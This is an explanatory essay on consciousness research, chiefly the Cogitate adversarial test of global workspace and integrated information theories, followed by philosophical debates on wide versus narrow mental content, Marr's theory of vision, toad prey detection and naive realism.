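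Lau and Megan Peters (2015) later tried to keep the criterion from affecting the results. They showed people two masked displays, only one of which contained a pattern. People judged the pattern's orientation in both, then chose which judgement they would rather bet on. Caution gives a person no reason to prefer either display, so it cannot distort the choice. Peters and Lau found no sign that people could judge the orientation above chance without also being able to choose the display that contained the pattern. Some apparent cases of unconscious perception may therefore be cases where people saw a little but said "unseen".

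Better scales do not remove the disagreement. Kiefer and Kammer (2024), in *The Relation Between Subjective and Objective Measures of Visual Awareness*, describe an experiment in which people saw simple shapes for between 16 and 192 milliseconds. A later analysis found that people could identify the shapes at shorter durations than they needed to report seeing them clearly. The gap was largest on a four-point scale from no experience to a clear one. *Human consciousness and cognition go hand in hand* argues that when researchers use this scale properly, people perform above chance only if they report at least a glimpse. However, Kiefer and Kammer cite an experiment that found exceptions under certain masking conditions.

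People's ratings of their experience can also be sensitive to stimuli that they cannot identify. In a study of 17 patients with damage to the visual areas on one side of the brain, four could not identify stimuli in the affected part of the visual field, yet they rated what they sensed differently on trials with and without a stimulus. Three of the four were at chance even when they only had to detect the stimulus. The rating scale included "I felt something" as well as "I saw something", which may be why it picked up sensations that the other tests missed. Asking for ratings can also change what researchers are trying to measure. In experiments where a barely visible stimulus normally influences the response to a later one, the influence disappeared when people had to rate the first stimulus's visibility on every trial.

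Irvine concludes that scientists should stop using the concept of consciousness and study the particular abilities that their methods reveal. Conflicting measures alone do not require this. The paraffin and ice tests conflicted too, but investigators kept the concepts of both heat and temperature and studied how they were related. Kiefer and Kammer recommend a similar approach. They privilege neither kind of measure and want researchers to find out when the two agree. The results so far are mixed, and Kiefer and Kammer know of no theory that explains them all.

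## What did a direct test of two theories of consciousness decide?

When measures of consciousness disagree, researchers can find support for almost any theory by choosing methods that suit it. In 2022, Itay Yaron and colleagues looked for signs of this in published experiments whose results researchers had related to at least one of four leading theories. They reviewed more than 400, according to Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023), and could largely predict which theory an experiment would support from its design alone. *Grand Challenges in Consciousness Research Across Perception, Cognition, Self, and Emotion* points out that most of the researchers had also interpreted their findings only afterwards, without setting out to test a critical prediction.

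Asking participants to report their experiences increases prefrontal activity, so researchers who ask for reports and researchers who don't can each keep confirming a different theory. An adversarial collaboration is meant to prevent this by having proponents of rival theories agree on one design, and on what each result would mean, before anyone collects the data.

In March 2018, 14 experts met in Seattle to plan such a test. Over the following months they found two designs that could separate GNWT from IIT. Although GNWT and higher-order theories also clearly differ as ideas, the group never found predictions different enough to test them against each other, and they left higher-order theories to another collaboration.

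### Two theories and their predictions

GNWT grew out of a 1988 proposal by the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compared the mind to early artificial intelligence systems in which separate programs shared information on a common "blackboard". Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues developed this into a theory of the brain, in which many specialised processes run unconsciously at the same time. A little of their information passes through a bottleneck into the workspace, a network of neurons in prefrontal, parietal and higher sensory areas. These neurons broadcast the information widely, which makes it conscious. New information enters the workspace in a sudden burst of activity called ignition.

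If the prefrontal cortex is central to the workspace, it should carry the content of whatever a person consciously sees. It should ignite about 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appears, and again after the picture disappears, because the person is then conscious of a blank screen. Between the two bursts, the brain could store the content without sustained firing. The prefrontal cortex should also briefly synchronise with the visual areas that recognise the picture, because the workspace shares information with them.

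IIT starts from experience rather than the brain. Giulio Tononi lists five features that he thinks every experience has: it exists for its subject, has a structure, is specific, is unified and has definite limits. He argues that a physical system with matching features must be able to influence itself as a whole, beyond what its parts can do separately.

A quantity called phi measures this power, roughly as the amount the system would lose if you cut it where the cut does the least damage. Suppose two units each copy the other's previous state. Cutting the connections between them destroys the pair's influence on its own next state, so phi is above zero. If each unit copies only itself, the cut changes nothing and the pair's phi is zero. According to IIT, a system is conscious if its phi is higher than that of any system it overlaps with, and the detailed pattern of causes and effects inside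 it determines what its experience is like.

Nobody can currently calculate phi for a human brain, so IIT's supporters argue from anatomy. Sensory areas at the back of the brain have dense, grid-like connections that should produce a high phi, while much of the prefrontal cortex seems to consist of more separate columns. IIT's supporters therefore expect decoding to work best from activity at the back of the brain, and not to improve when prefrontal activity is added. Activity at the back should also last as long as the experience. And because a person seeing a face experiences its contours and the face as a whole together, the early visual areas V1 and V2 should stay synchronised with the areas that respond to faces for as long as the person sees it.

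### A study in which every picture was visible

In the first of the two experiments, known as Cogitate, 256 participants did the same task while researchers recorded their brain activity in one of three ways (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025, *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*). Functional MRI tracked blood flow in 120 people, magnetoencephalography (MEG) detected the brain's magnetic fields in 102, and electrodes inside the skull recorded activity in 34 patients with epilepsy. Laboratories with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For functional MRI and MEG, they developed the analysis on a third of the usable data, fixed it in the preregistration, then ran it on the rest.

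Participants saw one picture at a time for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds. The pictures showed faces, objects, letters or meaningless letter-like shapes, facing forwards, left or right. In some blocks people looked for a particular face and a particular object, which made faces and objects relevant to the task and letters irrelevant. In other blocks this was reversed. A picture's direction and duration never mattered to the task.

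Everybody could see every picture, so the study could not compare seen with unseen stimuli and relied on a different argument. If a theory says that some brain process must accompany every conscious content, the absence of that process when someone clearly sees a picture counts against it. Finding the process is weaker evidence for the theory, because looking at a picture causes many kinds of brain activity that may have nothing to do with experience.

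### Where is the content?

The researchers trained a computer program to tell from brain activity what kind of picture a person was seeing. For faces and objects, they trained it on trials where these were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant, and vice versa, so that it could not rely on activity related to the task. A theory passed only if the areas it favoured carried enough information to distinguish at least one pair of categories and to tell the orientation of pictures in at least one category.

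| What the program distinguished | Recording method | Chance | Back of the brain | Prefrontal cortex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces from objects | Electrodes | 50% | Over 95% | About 70% |
| Faces from objects | Functional MRI | 50% | About 75% | About 60% |
| Which way a face pointed | Electrodes | 33% | About 95% | Not above chance |
| Which way a face pointed | MEG | 33% | About 75% | About 35% |
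| Which way a face pointed | Functional MRI | 33% | About 45% | Not above chance |

IIT met both requirements. GNWT met the first, but the only evidence that the prefrontal cortex carried information about face orientation came from MEG, which may have picked up signals from the back of the brain. The electrode data were about five to nine times more probable if the prefrontal areas carried no such information than if they did. The prefrontal cortex also carried no detectable information about which particular face or object a person was seeing.

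Adding prefrontal activity to activity from the back of the brain did not improve decoding. IIT's supporters had predicted this, but GNWT allows it too, because the workspace broadcasts information without adding any. An improvement could have counted against IIT, but its absence gives little reason to prefer IIT to GNWT. Ferrante and colleagues also treated this prediction as less critical for IIT, which concerns a system's influence on itself rather than what an observer can decode from it.

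### How long does the activity last?

The experiment used three durations to test whether brain activity lasts as long as the experience. At the back of the brain, 25 of 657 electrodes recorded activity that continued for as long as the picture was on the screen. Of these, 13 also responded differently to different categories, and most of the 13 responded more strongly to faces. But of the 53 electrodes that responded more strongly to faces, only 8 recorded the sustained activity IIT predicted. Most recorded only a brief response when the face appeared.

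In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted bursts at both the start and the end. The analysis could detect this pattern, because it found it at ten electrodes in visual areas. A later, exploratory analysis found one prefrontal electrode with both bursts, though they came after only about 0.15 seconds.

The researchers also asked how long the electrodes carried information about the picture. Information about its category lasted at the back of the brain, while in the prefrontal cortex it appeared briefly at the start and did not return at the end. The MEG data supported neither theory's predictions about how the brain maintains this information.

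By the agreed criteria, IIT passed and GNWT failed. But the criteria required sustained information about only one feature for IIT to pass, and the information about orientation was not sustained. When participants saw a left-facing face for a second and a half, the information about its direction was weak from the start and faded after half a second. IIT would also have failed if the criteria had required sustained information about every experienced feature. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a lenient rule, and they treat the lack of sustained information about orientation as a challenge to IIT.

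### Which areas synchronise?

Two areas synchronise when their electrical rhythms keep a steady relation to each other. The preregistered measure was pairwise phase consistency (PPC). For each trial, the researchers worked out how far one area's rhythm was ahead of the other's, as an angle θ. They then compared every pair of trials *j* and *k*:

PPC = the average of cos(θ<sub>*j*</sub> − θ<sub>*k*</sub>) over all pairs of trials

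If one area is always a quarter of a cycle ahead, every cosine is 1 and so is the PPC. If the lead varies at random, the cosines average about 0. But two areas that each respond to a picture after a fixed delay will also have a high PPC, even if neither influences the other.

Both theories' predictions about synchrony failed. The areas that recognise faces and objects did synchronise with V1 and V2, but only briefly and at low frequencies, and the areas' separate responses to the picture explained most of that synchrony. The electrodes detected no synchrony between the face and object areas and the prefrontal cortex in the period GNWT predicted. The evidence for no effect was fairly weak, though. In the electrode data, the likelihood ratios favouring it ranged from 1.15 to 4.9 for IIT's prediction and from 2.62 to 5.32 for GNWT's.

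The researchers then tried another measure, based on whether the strength of activity in two areas rises and falls together. With this measure, the electrode data showed the connection with the prefrontal cortex that GNWT predicted, while the connection with V1 and V2 was still too brief for IIT. The researchers had not preregistered this analysis for testing the theories, and Chis-Ciure (2026), in *No Support Beyond Reach*, notes that they added it only after the first measure had shown no connectivity. The result for GNWT is therefore a good reason to run another test, but it shouldn't count as a successful prediction.

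### How each side kept its core

Quanta Magazine reports that the team first announced the results in New York in June 2023, on a chart with passes in green and failures in red. IIT had slightly more green, but the project leaders insisted that neither theory had won. That evening the neuroscientist Christof Koch conceded a bet he had made with David Chalmers 25 years earlier, that researchers would by then have found the neural correlates of consciousness.

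Supporters of both theories could accept these results and keep their central ideas, as Ferrante and colleagues had expected. They distinguish each theory's mathematical or computational core (integrated information for IIT, the global workspace for GNWT) from its proposed implementation in the brain. They thought both cores were difficult to test directly, so they tested the implementations and acknowledged that theorists could revise these without changing the core.

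IIT's prediction about synchrony depends on three auxiliary assumptions: the back of the brain has the highest phi, the causal links that unite an experience produce sustained synchrony, and the electrodes can detect that synchrony. If the prediction fails, a supporter can blame any of these assumptions instead of the theory.

Melanie Boly, Koch and Tononi replied for IIT that the measurements were inadequate. According to Chis-Ciure's summary, they objected that only 12 electrodes were in V1 and V2, compared with several hundred in the prefrontal cortex. They also objected that the researchers had relaxed a rule limiting the analysis to electrodes with sustained activity, and that the researchers might have found the synchrony at lower frequencies.

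The shortage of electrodes is a serious problem, since the comparison for faces used data from only four patients. The complaint about the relaxed rule is weaker, because Ferrante and colleagues report similar results using only active electrodes. The low-frequency synchrony was also brief, so the existing data do not support the suggested revision.

Boly also said that the study corroborated IIT's claim that areas at the back of the brain are sufficient for consciousness. The results show that these areas carry detailed and sometimes lasting information, but not that a person could have the experience without the rest of the brain, because every participant's prefrontal cortex was working during the study. As Block remarked at the announcement, the results also do not favour IIT over other theories that base consciousness at the back of the brain.

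Dehaene, defending GNWT, replied that people's minds may have wandered before the picture disappeared, so that "consciousness became decoupled from the stimulus". If they did not notice the picture vanish, GNWT would not predict a second ignition. All parties had agreed beforehand to assume that people experienced each picture for its full duration. A control experiment with a surprise memory test had confirmed that people consciously saw the pictures, including the irrelevant ones. But someone can remember seeing a face without noticing exactly when it vanished. Ferrante and colleagues still find it surprising that such a clear change left no trace of a second ignition in the prefrontal cortex.

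Another reply from GNWT's side, *GNW theoretical framework and the ‘Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace’*, notes that the appearance of a picture triggered widespread activity even when the picture did not matter to the task, as GNWT predicts. The reply adds that a study using only visible pictures could not test the theory's most central predictions, which concern the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is a fair description of the design, but the design also limits how much that first burst of activity can support GNWT, since Block's objection about unreported thought applies here too.

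Dehaene also told Quanta Magazine that the study had not really tested IIT's mathematical core. Chis-Ciure points out that Dehaene nevertheless took the prefrontal response as confirming the workspace account. Chis-Ciure wants researchers to decide in advance how much of a theory each result can support. Some critics go further and use the unfolding argument to claim that no experiment could test IIT's core.

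A failed prediction can still lower the probability of IIT's core a little. Suppose you thought the core had a 30% chance of being true and that, if it is true, there was a 50% chance that conscious experience involves sustained synchrony. Suppose also, for simplicity, that there is no such synchrony if the core is false. The researchers have an 80% chance of getting the right answer, whether or not there is synchrony. If they find none, your confidence in the core should fall from 30% to about 21%. Your confidence that experience involves synchrony if the core is true should fall much further, from 50% to 20%.

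With the same numbers, a positive result would have raised the probability of IIT's core to about 52%. So IIT's supporters can reasonably blame most of the failure on the assumption about synchrony. But if they would have counted a success as evidence for the core, they have to accept that the failure is some evidence against it.

### What the results changed

The most useful result for other theories is probably the failure to find information about a stimulus's orientation in the prefrontal cortex. Ferrante and colleagues say this challenges both GNWT and the higher-order theories that place the detail of an experience there. The results are easier to reconcile with the pointer view, which places that detail in visual areas.

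The electrodes detected information about category in the prefrontal cortex, so they were sensitive enough to pick up some content there. But each electrode, like a scanner, records many neurons together and could miss differences between neighbouring ones. The evidence for the pointer view is therefore stronger than it was, but recordings from single neurons could still overturn it.

Theories that link consciousness to local activity in visual areas share IIT's prediction that this activity lasts, so they also gain some support. *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within*, a review of recordings from inside the human brain, reports the same general pattern across other studies, with sustained activity in visual areas and briefer activity in frontal ones. But few other theories predict sustained synchrony with V1 and V2, so the failure to find it mainly affects IIT.

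GNWT's supporters have also changed what they predict. In Cogitate, they expected activity to return to its baseline between two bursts. Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, describe a version of the theory in which the workspace actively maintains the content for as long as the person is conscious of it. In this version, a second burst follows only if the person is aware that the stimulus has ended, so GNWT can now pass the timing test without a second burst.

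This revision makes sense, but it makes the theory harder to test with people who are only watching. Researchers could ask people to report when the picture disappears, which would ensure that they noticed. If there were still no second burst, that would be strong evidence against GNWT. If there were one, it might come from the reporting task, as the P3b seems to.

The psychologist Olivia Carter doubted the comparison itself, telling Quanta Magazine that IIT concerns what experience is like, while GNWT is more about working memory and attention. If she is right, IIT may be a theory of phenomenal consciousness and GNWT a theory of access consciousness, and both could be true. Dehaene rejects this, saying "I don't believe in purified consciousness." He thinks that once we have explained access, there is no experience left to explain. The Cogitate results do not decide between these positions,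 because participants both experienced the pictures and had access to them.

The team also planned a second experiment to compare seen with unseen stimuli. *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace* describes using attention to make some stimuli invisible while keeping them physically as strong as the visible ones. Dehaene preferred this design, in which faces and objects appear while people play a video game. It supplies the comparison missing from the first experiment, but it brings back the problem of separating consciousness from its prerequisites and consequences.

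### Tests that intervene in the brain

A newer collaboration tests GNWT and IIT in monkeys and mice. Gibbons and colleagues published its protocol in February 2026, before reporting any results. The animals see or hear clear stimuli and respond only to some of them, while fine probes record from individual neurons. On some trials, the researchers disrupt the prefrontal cortex, using electrical stimulation in monkeys and light that silences neurons in genetically modified mice. Cogitate, by contrast, could only observe whether prefrontal activity accompanied perception.

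Both theories could pass this part of the study. GNWT passes if disrupting the prefrontal cortex changes how well researchers can decode the stimulus from parietal cortex in monkeys and makes decoding worse in mice. IIT passes if decoding from parietal and sensory areas together stays above chance. For example, if accuracy fell from 80% to 65%, with chance at 50%, both theories could pass.

IIT's criterion is also easy to meet even if GNWT is true, because sensory areas process much information unconsciously according to GNWT. Successful decoding would show that information about the stimulus had survived, but not that the animal still experienced it. A complete loss of that information would be much more surprising if IIT is true, and the absence of any effect on parietal cortex would be hard to explain if GNWT is true, but results between these two would be less decisive.

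Another collaboration, INTREPID, compares IIT with two other theories. Karl Friston's active inference treats the brain as predicting its sensory input and choosing actions that reduce its uncertainty. Cyriel Pennartz's neurorepresentationalism treats experience as the brain's best current model of the body and its surroundings. In *Integrated information and predictive processing theories of consciousness*, Corcoran, Haun and colleagues (2025) set out hypotheses for all three theories and discuss which ones concern a theory's core and which concern its auxiliary assumptions. They also propose combining the data from different experiments into a single measure of support for each theory.

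One question in Templeton World Charity Foundation's *Testing Integrated Information Theory & Predictive Processing Accounts of Consciousness* (2025) is whether inactive neurons can contribute to consciousness. This question is much more central to IIT than where activity occurs. Phi depends on what the parts of a system could do to one another, so a silent neuron contributes to phi if it could have fired, but not if researchers have made it unable to fire. IIT therefore implies that disabling silent neurons could change an experience even if every other neuron kept firing exactly as before. A theory on which experience depends only on actual activity implies that the experience would stay the same.

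Such a change would be hard to detect. If all the other neurons fired as before, the person would move and speak as before, so their report could not reveal the change. In practice, disabling neurons would probably alter activity elsewhere in the brain and might alter the report. But then a rival theory could explain the new report by the new activity.

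## Does it matter to experiments whether mental content depends on the surroundings?

Disabling a silent neuron would at least change something inside the brain. Many philosophers think that two people could have different thoughts even if nothing inside them differed, because what people think about depends partly on their surroundings.

Hilary Putnam's 1975 argument for this kind of view uses an imaginary planet called Twin Earth. It is just like Earth, except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps is XYZ, a different chemical that looks and tastes the same as H<sub>2</sub>O. A woman on Earth in 1750, before anyone knew what water was made of, has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth. Both say "Water is good to drink", but the woman on Earth is talking about H<sub>2</sub>O and her twin about XYZ. (Human bodies contain a lot of water, so the two could not be exact duplicates, but the example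 works equally well with gold.) Putnam's argument was about the meanings of words, and other philosophers soon applied it to thoughts.

Tyler Burge, one of the two critics of the tilted coin experiments, argued in 1979 that the content of a person's thoughts also depends on the people around them. In his example, a man believes he has arthritis in his thigh. He is wrong, because arthritis affects only the joints. His duplicate lives in a community where people use the word "arthritis" for a wider group of ailments that includes the one in his thigh. When the duplicate says "I have arthritis in my thigh", he is right. Burge concludes that only the first man has a belief about arthritis.

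Wide content depends partly on a person's surroundings, while narrow content depends only on their internal state. The twins' beliefs about the liquids differ in wide content but share whatever narrow content they have. Burge used "individualism" for the thesis that physically identical people are also psychologically identical, and that psychologists should therefore ignore any difference between people that comes only from outside them.

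### Are the causes of behaviour all in the head?

Jerry Fodor argued in *Psychosemantics* (1987) that a scientific psychology must be individualistic. He thought sciences classify things by their causal powers, meaning the effects they would have in every naturally possible situation. If the twins swapped planets, each would drink the local liquid just as the other had, so their thoughts have the same causal powers.

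Fodor illustrated this by calling every particle in the universe an H-particle when a certain coin is heads up and a T-particle when it is tails up. Turning the coin over changes every particle from one kind to the other, but the change doesn't matter to physics because the particles behave exactly as before. Fodor thought that classifying thoughts by the chemistry of the local water would be just as pointless.

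One objection is that the twins do behave differently, since one asks for water and the other asks for XYZ. Fodor replied that if this counted as a difference in behaviour, the twins' brain states would have different effects, and we would have to say that their brains differ too, which is absurd.

Egan (1991), in *Must Psychology Be Individualistic?*, answers Fodor with an example of two identical answering machines. One, made for single people, plays "I love you. Please leave a message." The other belongs to the Isle of View Hotel and plays "Isle of View. Please leave a message." The machines make the same sounds, but their messages differ because people use the machines in different places. The twins' behaviour could likewise differ even if their brains don't. But this doesn't show that their thoughts differ, because their surroundings alone might explain the difference in behaviour.

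Burge agrees with Fodor that the world affects the mind only through the body. "Causation is local", he writes. But he argues that scientists can still classify mental states by their relation to the world. He thinks psychologists already do this when they describe people as believing something about arthritis or seeing the shape of a distant object. Egan points out that other sciences classify things in similar ways. Geologists distinguish igneous from sedimentary rock by how each formed, and biologists would assign an animal exactly like a pterodactyl to a new species if it had different ancestors.

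Egan thinks H-particles are a bad idea because they explain nothing new, not because they depend on something outside the particle. We can also ask whether wide content explains anything new, and two examples from Brian Loar suggest that it often adds little. In one, we find a diary that reads "No swimming today; the water is too rough", but we don't know which planet it came from. We can still explain why the writer stayed out of the water and predict what she will do if the wind drops.

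In Loar's other example, Paul believes he has arthritis in his ankles. On a visit to Paris he hears of a disease called "arthrite", does not realise it is arthritis, and decides that he has that too. Both beliefs have the same wide content, that he has arthritis in his ankles. But only the one he formed in English combines with his belief that people with arthritis should take aspirin. A psychologist who knew only the wide content would wrongly expect the belief he formed in Paris to lead him to take aspirin too.

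An experimenter could measure this difference, but it comes from inside Paul's head. A defender of wide content can allow for it by saying that Paul thinks of one disease in two ways. So Paul's case shows that wide content is not enough to predict behaviour, but it doesn't show that psychologists should do without wide content.

### Three readings of Marr's theory

Both sides looked to David Marr's *Vision* (1982) to find out what working psychologists assume. Marr asked how the visual system works out the three-dimensional shapes of objects from flat images on the retina. His theory describes a series of stages. An early one, the primal sketch, records where and how light intensity changes across the image. A later one, the 2.5-D sketch, records the distance and slant of the visible surfaces from the viewer's position.

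Many different scenes could produce the same image, so the visual system has to rely on assumptions about the world. One of these is that if a set of moving points could belong to a single rigid object, they do. Shimon Ullman proved that three views of four non-coplanar points on a rigid object are enough to determine the points' three-dimensional arrangement. A visual system that assumes rigidity will usually be right in our world, where most things are rigid.

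In 1986 Burge argued that Marr's theory of vision uses wide content, because it classifies visual states by what they represent, and what they represent depends on what normally causes them. If something else normally caused exactly the same activity in the eyes and brain, the states would represent something else, and the theory would classify them differently.

Suppose thin shadows normally cause a certain visual state in our world, and thin cracks normally cause the same state in another. On Burge's reading, the state represents a shadow in our world and a crack in the other. Gabriel Segal (1989) denied that the normal cause determines what the state represents. On his reading, the state has the same narrow content in both worlds, roughly "crack or shadow".

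Egan disagrees with both. She argues that Marr's theory consists of the mathematical functions that the visual system computes and the ways it computes them. Talk of edges and surfaces helps readers understand the theory and see why the system works well in our world, but it is not part of the theory. She notes that many elements of the primal sketch are features of the image, such as blobs and the ends of lines, and that some early elements correspond to nothing identifiable in the scene. She objects that Segal's narrow contents would have to list every possible normal cause, and that an abstract property of the image would explain just as much.

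*Content Computation and Externalism* notes that each reading has found other supporters. *Individualism and Marr's Computational Theory of Vision* (1996) describes and rejects a further view, that the whole debate was misguided.

Now suppose that experimenters show a thin crack to someone from the world of shadows, and the person presses the button for "shadow":

| Reading | What the state represents | Did the visual system make an error? | Expected response |
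|---|---|---|---|
| Burge | A shadow | Yes | "Shadow" |
| Segal | A crack or a shadow | No, the error came later | "Shadow" |
| Egan | Nothing, as far as the theory itself is concerned | The theory itself does not settle this | "Shadow" |

The experimenters could also measure how faint a mark the person can detect, how long the person takes to respond, and which marks the person confuses. None of the interpretations gives them a reason to expect different results.

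### Must duplicates give the same data?

No experiment on duplicates could distinguish these readings if a person's internal state, together with what reaches the senses, fixes the probability of everything the person does next. When two duplicates receive the same stimulation, each possible movement, sound and brain signal then has the same probability for both. Burge, Segal and Egan can all accept this, so the likelihood ratio between any two of the readings is 1 whatever happens.

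The argument works only if researchers describe the data without mentioning the surroundings. If they write "she asked for water" for one twin and "she asked for XYZ" for the other, their records will differ only because they have already classified the behaviour by its wide content. Sound recordings of the twins would be identical, as they would be for the answering machines.

The twins also stop being duplicates as soon as their worlds affect them differently. If each passes an electric current through a glass of the local liquid, the woman on Earth will get hydrogen and oxygen, and her twin will presumably get something else. They will then say different things, but their brains will also differ because they have seen different results. Everyone expects this, whatever their view of content.

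Real experiments compare people who differ internally, and in these experiments the surroundings are very informative. A researcher who knows that most objects are rigid can guess that the visual system will assume rigidity. This doesn't favour wide content, because Segal and Egan can make the same guess just by supposing that evolution or learning fitted the visual system to its world. Something can help cause an internal state, and so help us predict it, without being part of what makes it the state it is.

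The readings differ more in how they generalise results. If someone were moved to a world where most things bend as they move, all three philosophers should expect that person to keep seeing objects as rigid for a while, often wrongly. Egan argues that Marr's theory would remain true of this person, because the visual system would still compute the same functions. She thinks that on Burge's account the theory would have to change, because the contents would change, and she finds this implausible.

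Egan therefore thinks the choice between wide and narrow classification depends on what researchers want to explain. Those who study the mechanism of vision have good reason to ignore the surroundings, because they want to know how the mechanism would work elsewhere too. Social psychologists study how people behave in a particular society, so they have good reason to include the surroundings.

Other researchers have tried to measure how far internal structure alone determines content. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (2025) starts from the idea that a brain state for seeing a red square could not equally well stand for a green triangle. It measures a representation's ambiguity by how widely probability is spread over its possible interpretations. This measure could show that the relations among a network's states fit one interpretation better than another, but the result depends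 on which interpretations are considered. If they include both H<sub>2</sub>O and XYZ, the twins' internal structure fits both equally well.

### What does a toad's prey detector represent?

Twin Earth is imaginary, and Marr's theory covers a very complicated system. Toads are simpler, and biologists know a lot about how they hunt. Jörg-Peter Ewert and his colleagues began to study this in the 1960s. Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes how they moved flat black shapes in a circle around a toad and counted how often it turned towards the shapes.

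The toads hunted a stripe that moved lengthwise, like a worm, but not the same stripe moving sideways, which the researchers called the "anti-worm". Their response depended on the stripe's orientation relative to its direction of movement, not on whether it was horizontal or vertical. Toads make this distinction as soon as they have changed from tadpoles, before they have caught anything.

The researchers also recorded from T5.2 cells, which are in a part of the midbrain that receives signals from the eyes. When a worm-like stripe appeared, a cell fired rapidly and the toad then turned or snapped. The anti-worm produced only one or two impulses, and the toad stayed still. When the researchers destroyed an area that normally inhibits these cells, both the cells and the toad stopped distinguishing worms from anti-worms. Electrically stimulating the layer that contains the cells made toads hunt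 when there was nothing to catch.

The cells help the toad find food, but philosophers disagree about what the cells' firing represents. Neander (2015), in *Why I'm not a Content Pragmatist*, compares three candidates: prey, food, and something worm-like, meaning something elongated, about the right size, and moving lengthwise. If the content is food, the cells make an error when they fire at a strip of cardboard moving lengthwise. If the content is something worm-like, they are right about the cardboard but make an error if brain damage causes them to fire at a stunned cricket moving sideways, which is food but not worm-like.

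Fodor raised a similar problem about frogs. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises it by supposing that all flies, and only flies, are small, dark, flying things. A frog that catches one always catches the other, so there seems to be no biological reason to say that the frog represents flies rather than small, dark, flying things.

The problem is especially hard for teleological theories of content, which use a state's biological function to explain what it represents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, supporters usually take a thing's function to be what natural selection or a similar process selected it for. This makes content wide, since two toads could be identical inside but have different evolutionary histories.

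Teleological theories differ over which part of the history matters. According to Roloff's summary in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions*, Ruth Millikan's theory is roughly that a state represents whatever has to be the case for it to fulfil its function. Snapping at cardboard does not feed a toad, so this theory favours the view that the toad's state represents food. *Teleosemantics* (2016) also considers how animals use signals, and argues that the behaviour of whoever responds to a monkey's alarm call determines what the call means. Neander considers what the toad's cells respond to, which favours the view that the state represents something worm-like.

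Neander argues that we need to say what a toad represents only when we explain the toad's own abilities. Ecologists can say that toads eat certain prey without supposing that toads represent anything as prey. Biologists can explain how toads stay fed by saying that toads recognise a visible pattern and that animals with this pattern are often edible. But to explain how a toad sees, we need to know what information its visual system extracts from light. That system must represent visible features, such as shape and movement, before it can represent an invisible one, such as being nourishing.

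*No Evidential Test for Naturalistic Theories of Content* (2026) objects that a later version of Neander's argument is circular. Biologists have shown that the cells respond to worm-like things, but to conclude that the cells *represent* worm-like things, we need the premise that a state represents something only if that thing can cause it. This premise comes from Neander's theory, so the biology cannot be independent evidence for it.

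The objection seems right, but Neander's point about ecologists does not depend on that premise. It needs a different one, that a toad represents only what we must mention to explain its abilities, and Millikan's supporters can reject that premise too.

Scientists' own descriptions do not settle the matter. Ewert prefers "prey detector" to "worm detector", but by "prey" he means a category of shapes that toads hunt, which can include a piece of cardboard, so his preference need not count against Neander. The 2026 paper finds the same problem in research on cells that help moths escape from bats. One study describes the cells as representing a bat's calls, another the risk of being eaten, and a third ultrasound.

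Ganson (2026), in *The dual role of sensory systems*, argues that biologists have good reason to say that the moth's auditory system conveys information about both high-frequency sound and the threat from bats. The sound shaped the evolution of the moth's ear, and the threat shaped that of its escape response. Ganson agrees with Neander that mainstream cognitive science supports the claim about sound, but argues that sensory ecology, which studies what information animals need, shows that the claim about the threat is also true.

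These theories are all compatible with the same data because they make the same claims about what makes the cells fire, what the toad then does and why evolution favoured this. Philosophers who think the cells represent food expect them to fire at cardboard too, and count this as an error, so an experimenter who refuted the claim that the cells fire only at edible things would not refute their view.

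Even the toad's strangest mistake doesn't settle whether its cells represent food or something worm-like. Toads snap at the front end of the stripe when it is black on a white background, but when it is white on black, they snap at the back end and usually miss. According to Ewert, they aim where the light dims, which is at the front of a black stripe and the back of a white one. Someone who thinks the cells represent food can say the toad is wrong about where the food is. Neander can say it is wrong about where the worm-like thing is, since she allows that the same state can also represent a location.

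Egan takes such disagreements as a reason to think that contents depend on researchers' interests, a view she developed in her 2025 book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Neander had already objected to views of this kind. A researcher's aim of explaining vision is itself a mental state with content. If all content depended on researchers' aims, she asks, what would give those aims their content?

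### Does vision science refute naive realism?

Burge thinks that vision science contradicts naive realism, a philosophical theory of seeing. The theory says that when you look at an oak tree, your experience is a direct relation between you and the tree. The tree is part of the experience, as a car is part of a car crash, so you could not have had that experience without the tree. On this view, not only the content of an experience but the experience itself depends on the surroundings.

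If you had a perfect hallucination of an oak, there would be no tree for you to be related to. Naive realists usually say that the hallucination is a fundamentally different kind of experience from seeing a real oak, even if you could not tell the difference. This view is called disjunctivism.

In 2005 Burge argued that disjunctivism is incompatible with what scientists know about vision. French and Phillips (2023), in *Naïve Realism, the Slightest Philosophy, and the Slightest Science*, explain that he relies on what he calls the "Proximality Principle". According to this principle, the stimulation of a person's senses and the condition of their mind and brain together determine which perceptual state they are in. Both could be the same whether the person is seeing an oak or hallucinating one, so Burge infers that seeing the oak and hallucinating it are states of the same fundamental kind,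 which disjunctivists deny. He also argues that vision science treats these states as representations of the world, rather than as relations to it.

French and Phillips accept the science but reject the inference. They say naive realism is a theory of what experience consists in, not what causes it. The visual system may well produce the same representation of an oak whether or not a tree is there. The representation helps put you in contact with the tree if there is one, and otherwise helps produce a state you can't distinguish from seeing.

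French and Phillips adapt an analogy from John Campbell, in which a pane stays transparent only if something constantly adjusts it to suit the scene behind it. The adjustments might require complicated calculations about the scene. But when they succeed, you see the scene through the pane, not a picture of the scene on it. French and Phillips suggest that the brain's calculations could play the same role in vision.

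Burge finds this hard to accept, because he thinks psychologists are trying to explain perception in the ordinary sense. French and Phillips reply that they can explain how seeing comes about without explaining everything that seeing is. Similarly, a chemist can explain a lot about the clay a statue is made of without explaining everything about the statue, which, unlike the clay, would not survive being squashed flat. John McDowell also argues that disjunctivism is compatible with the science, and Burge replied to an earlier version of McDowell's defence in 2011.

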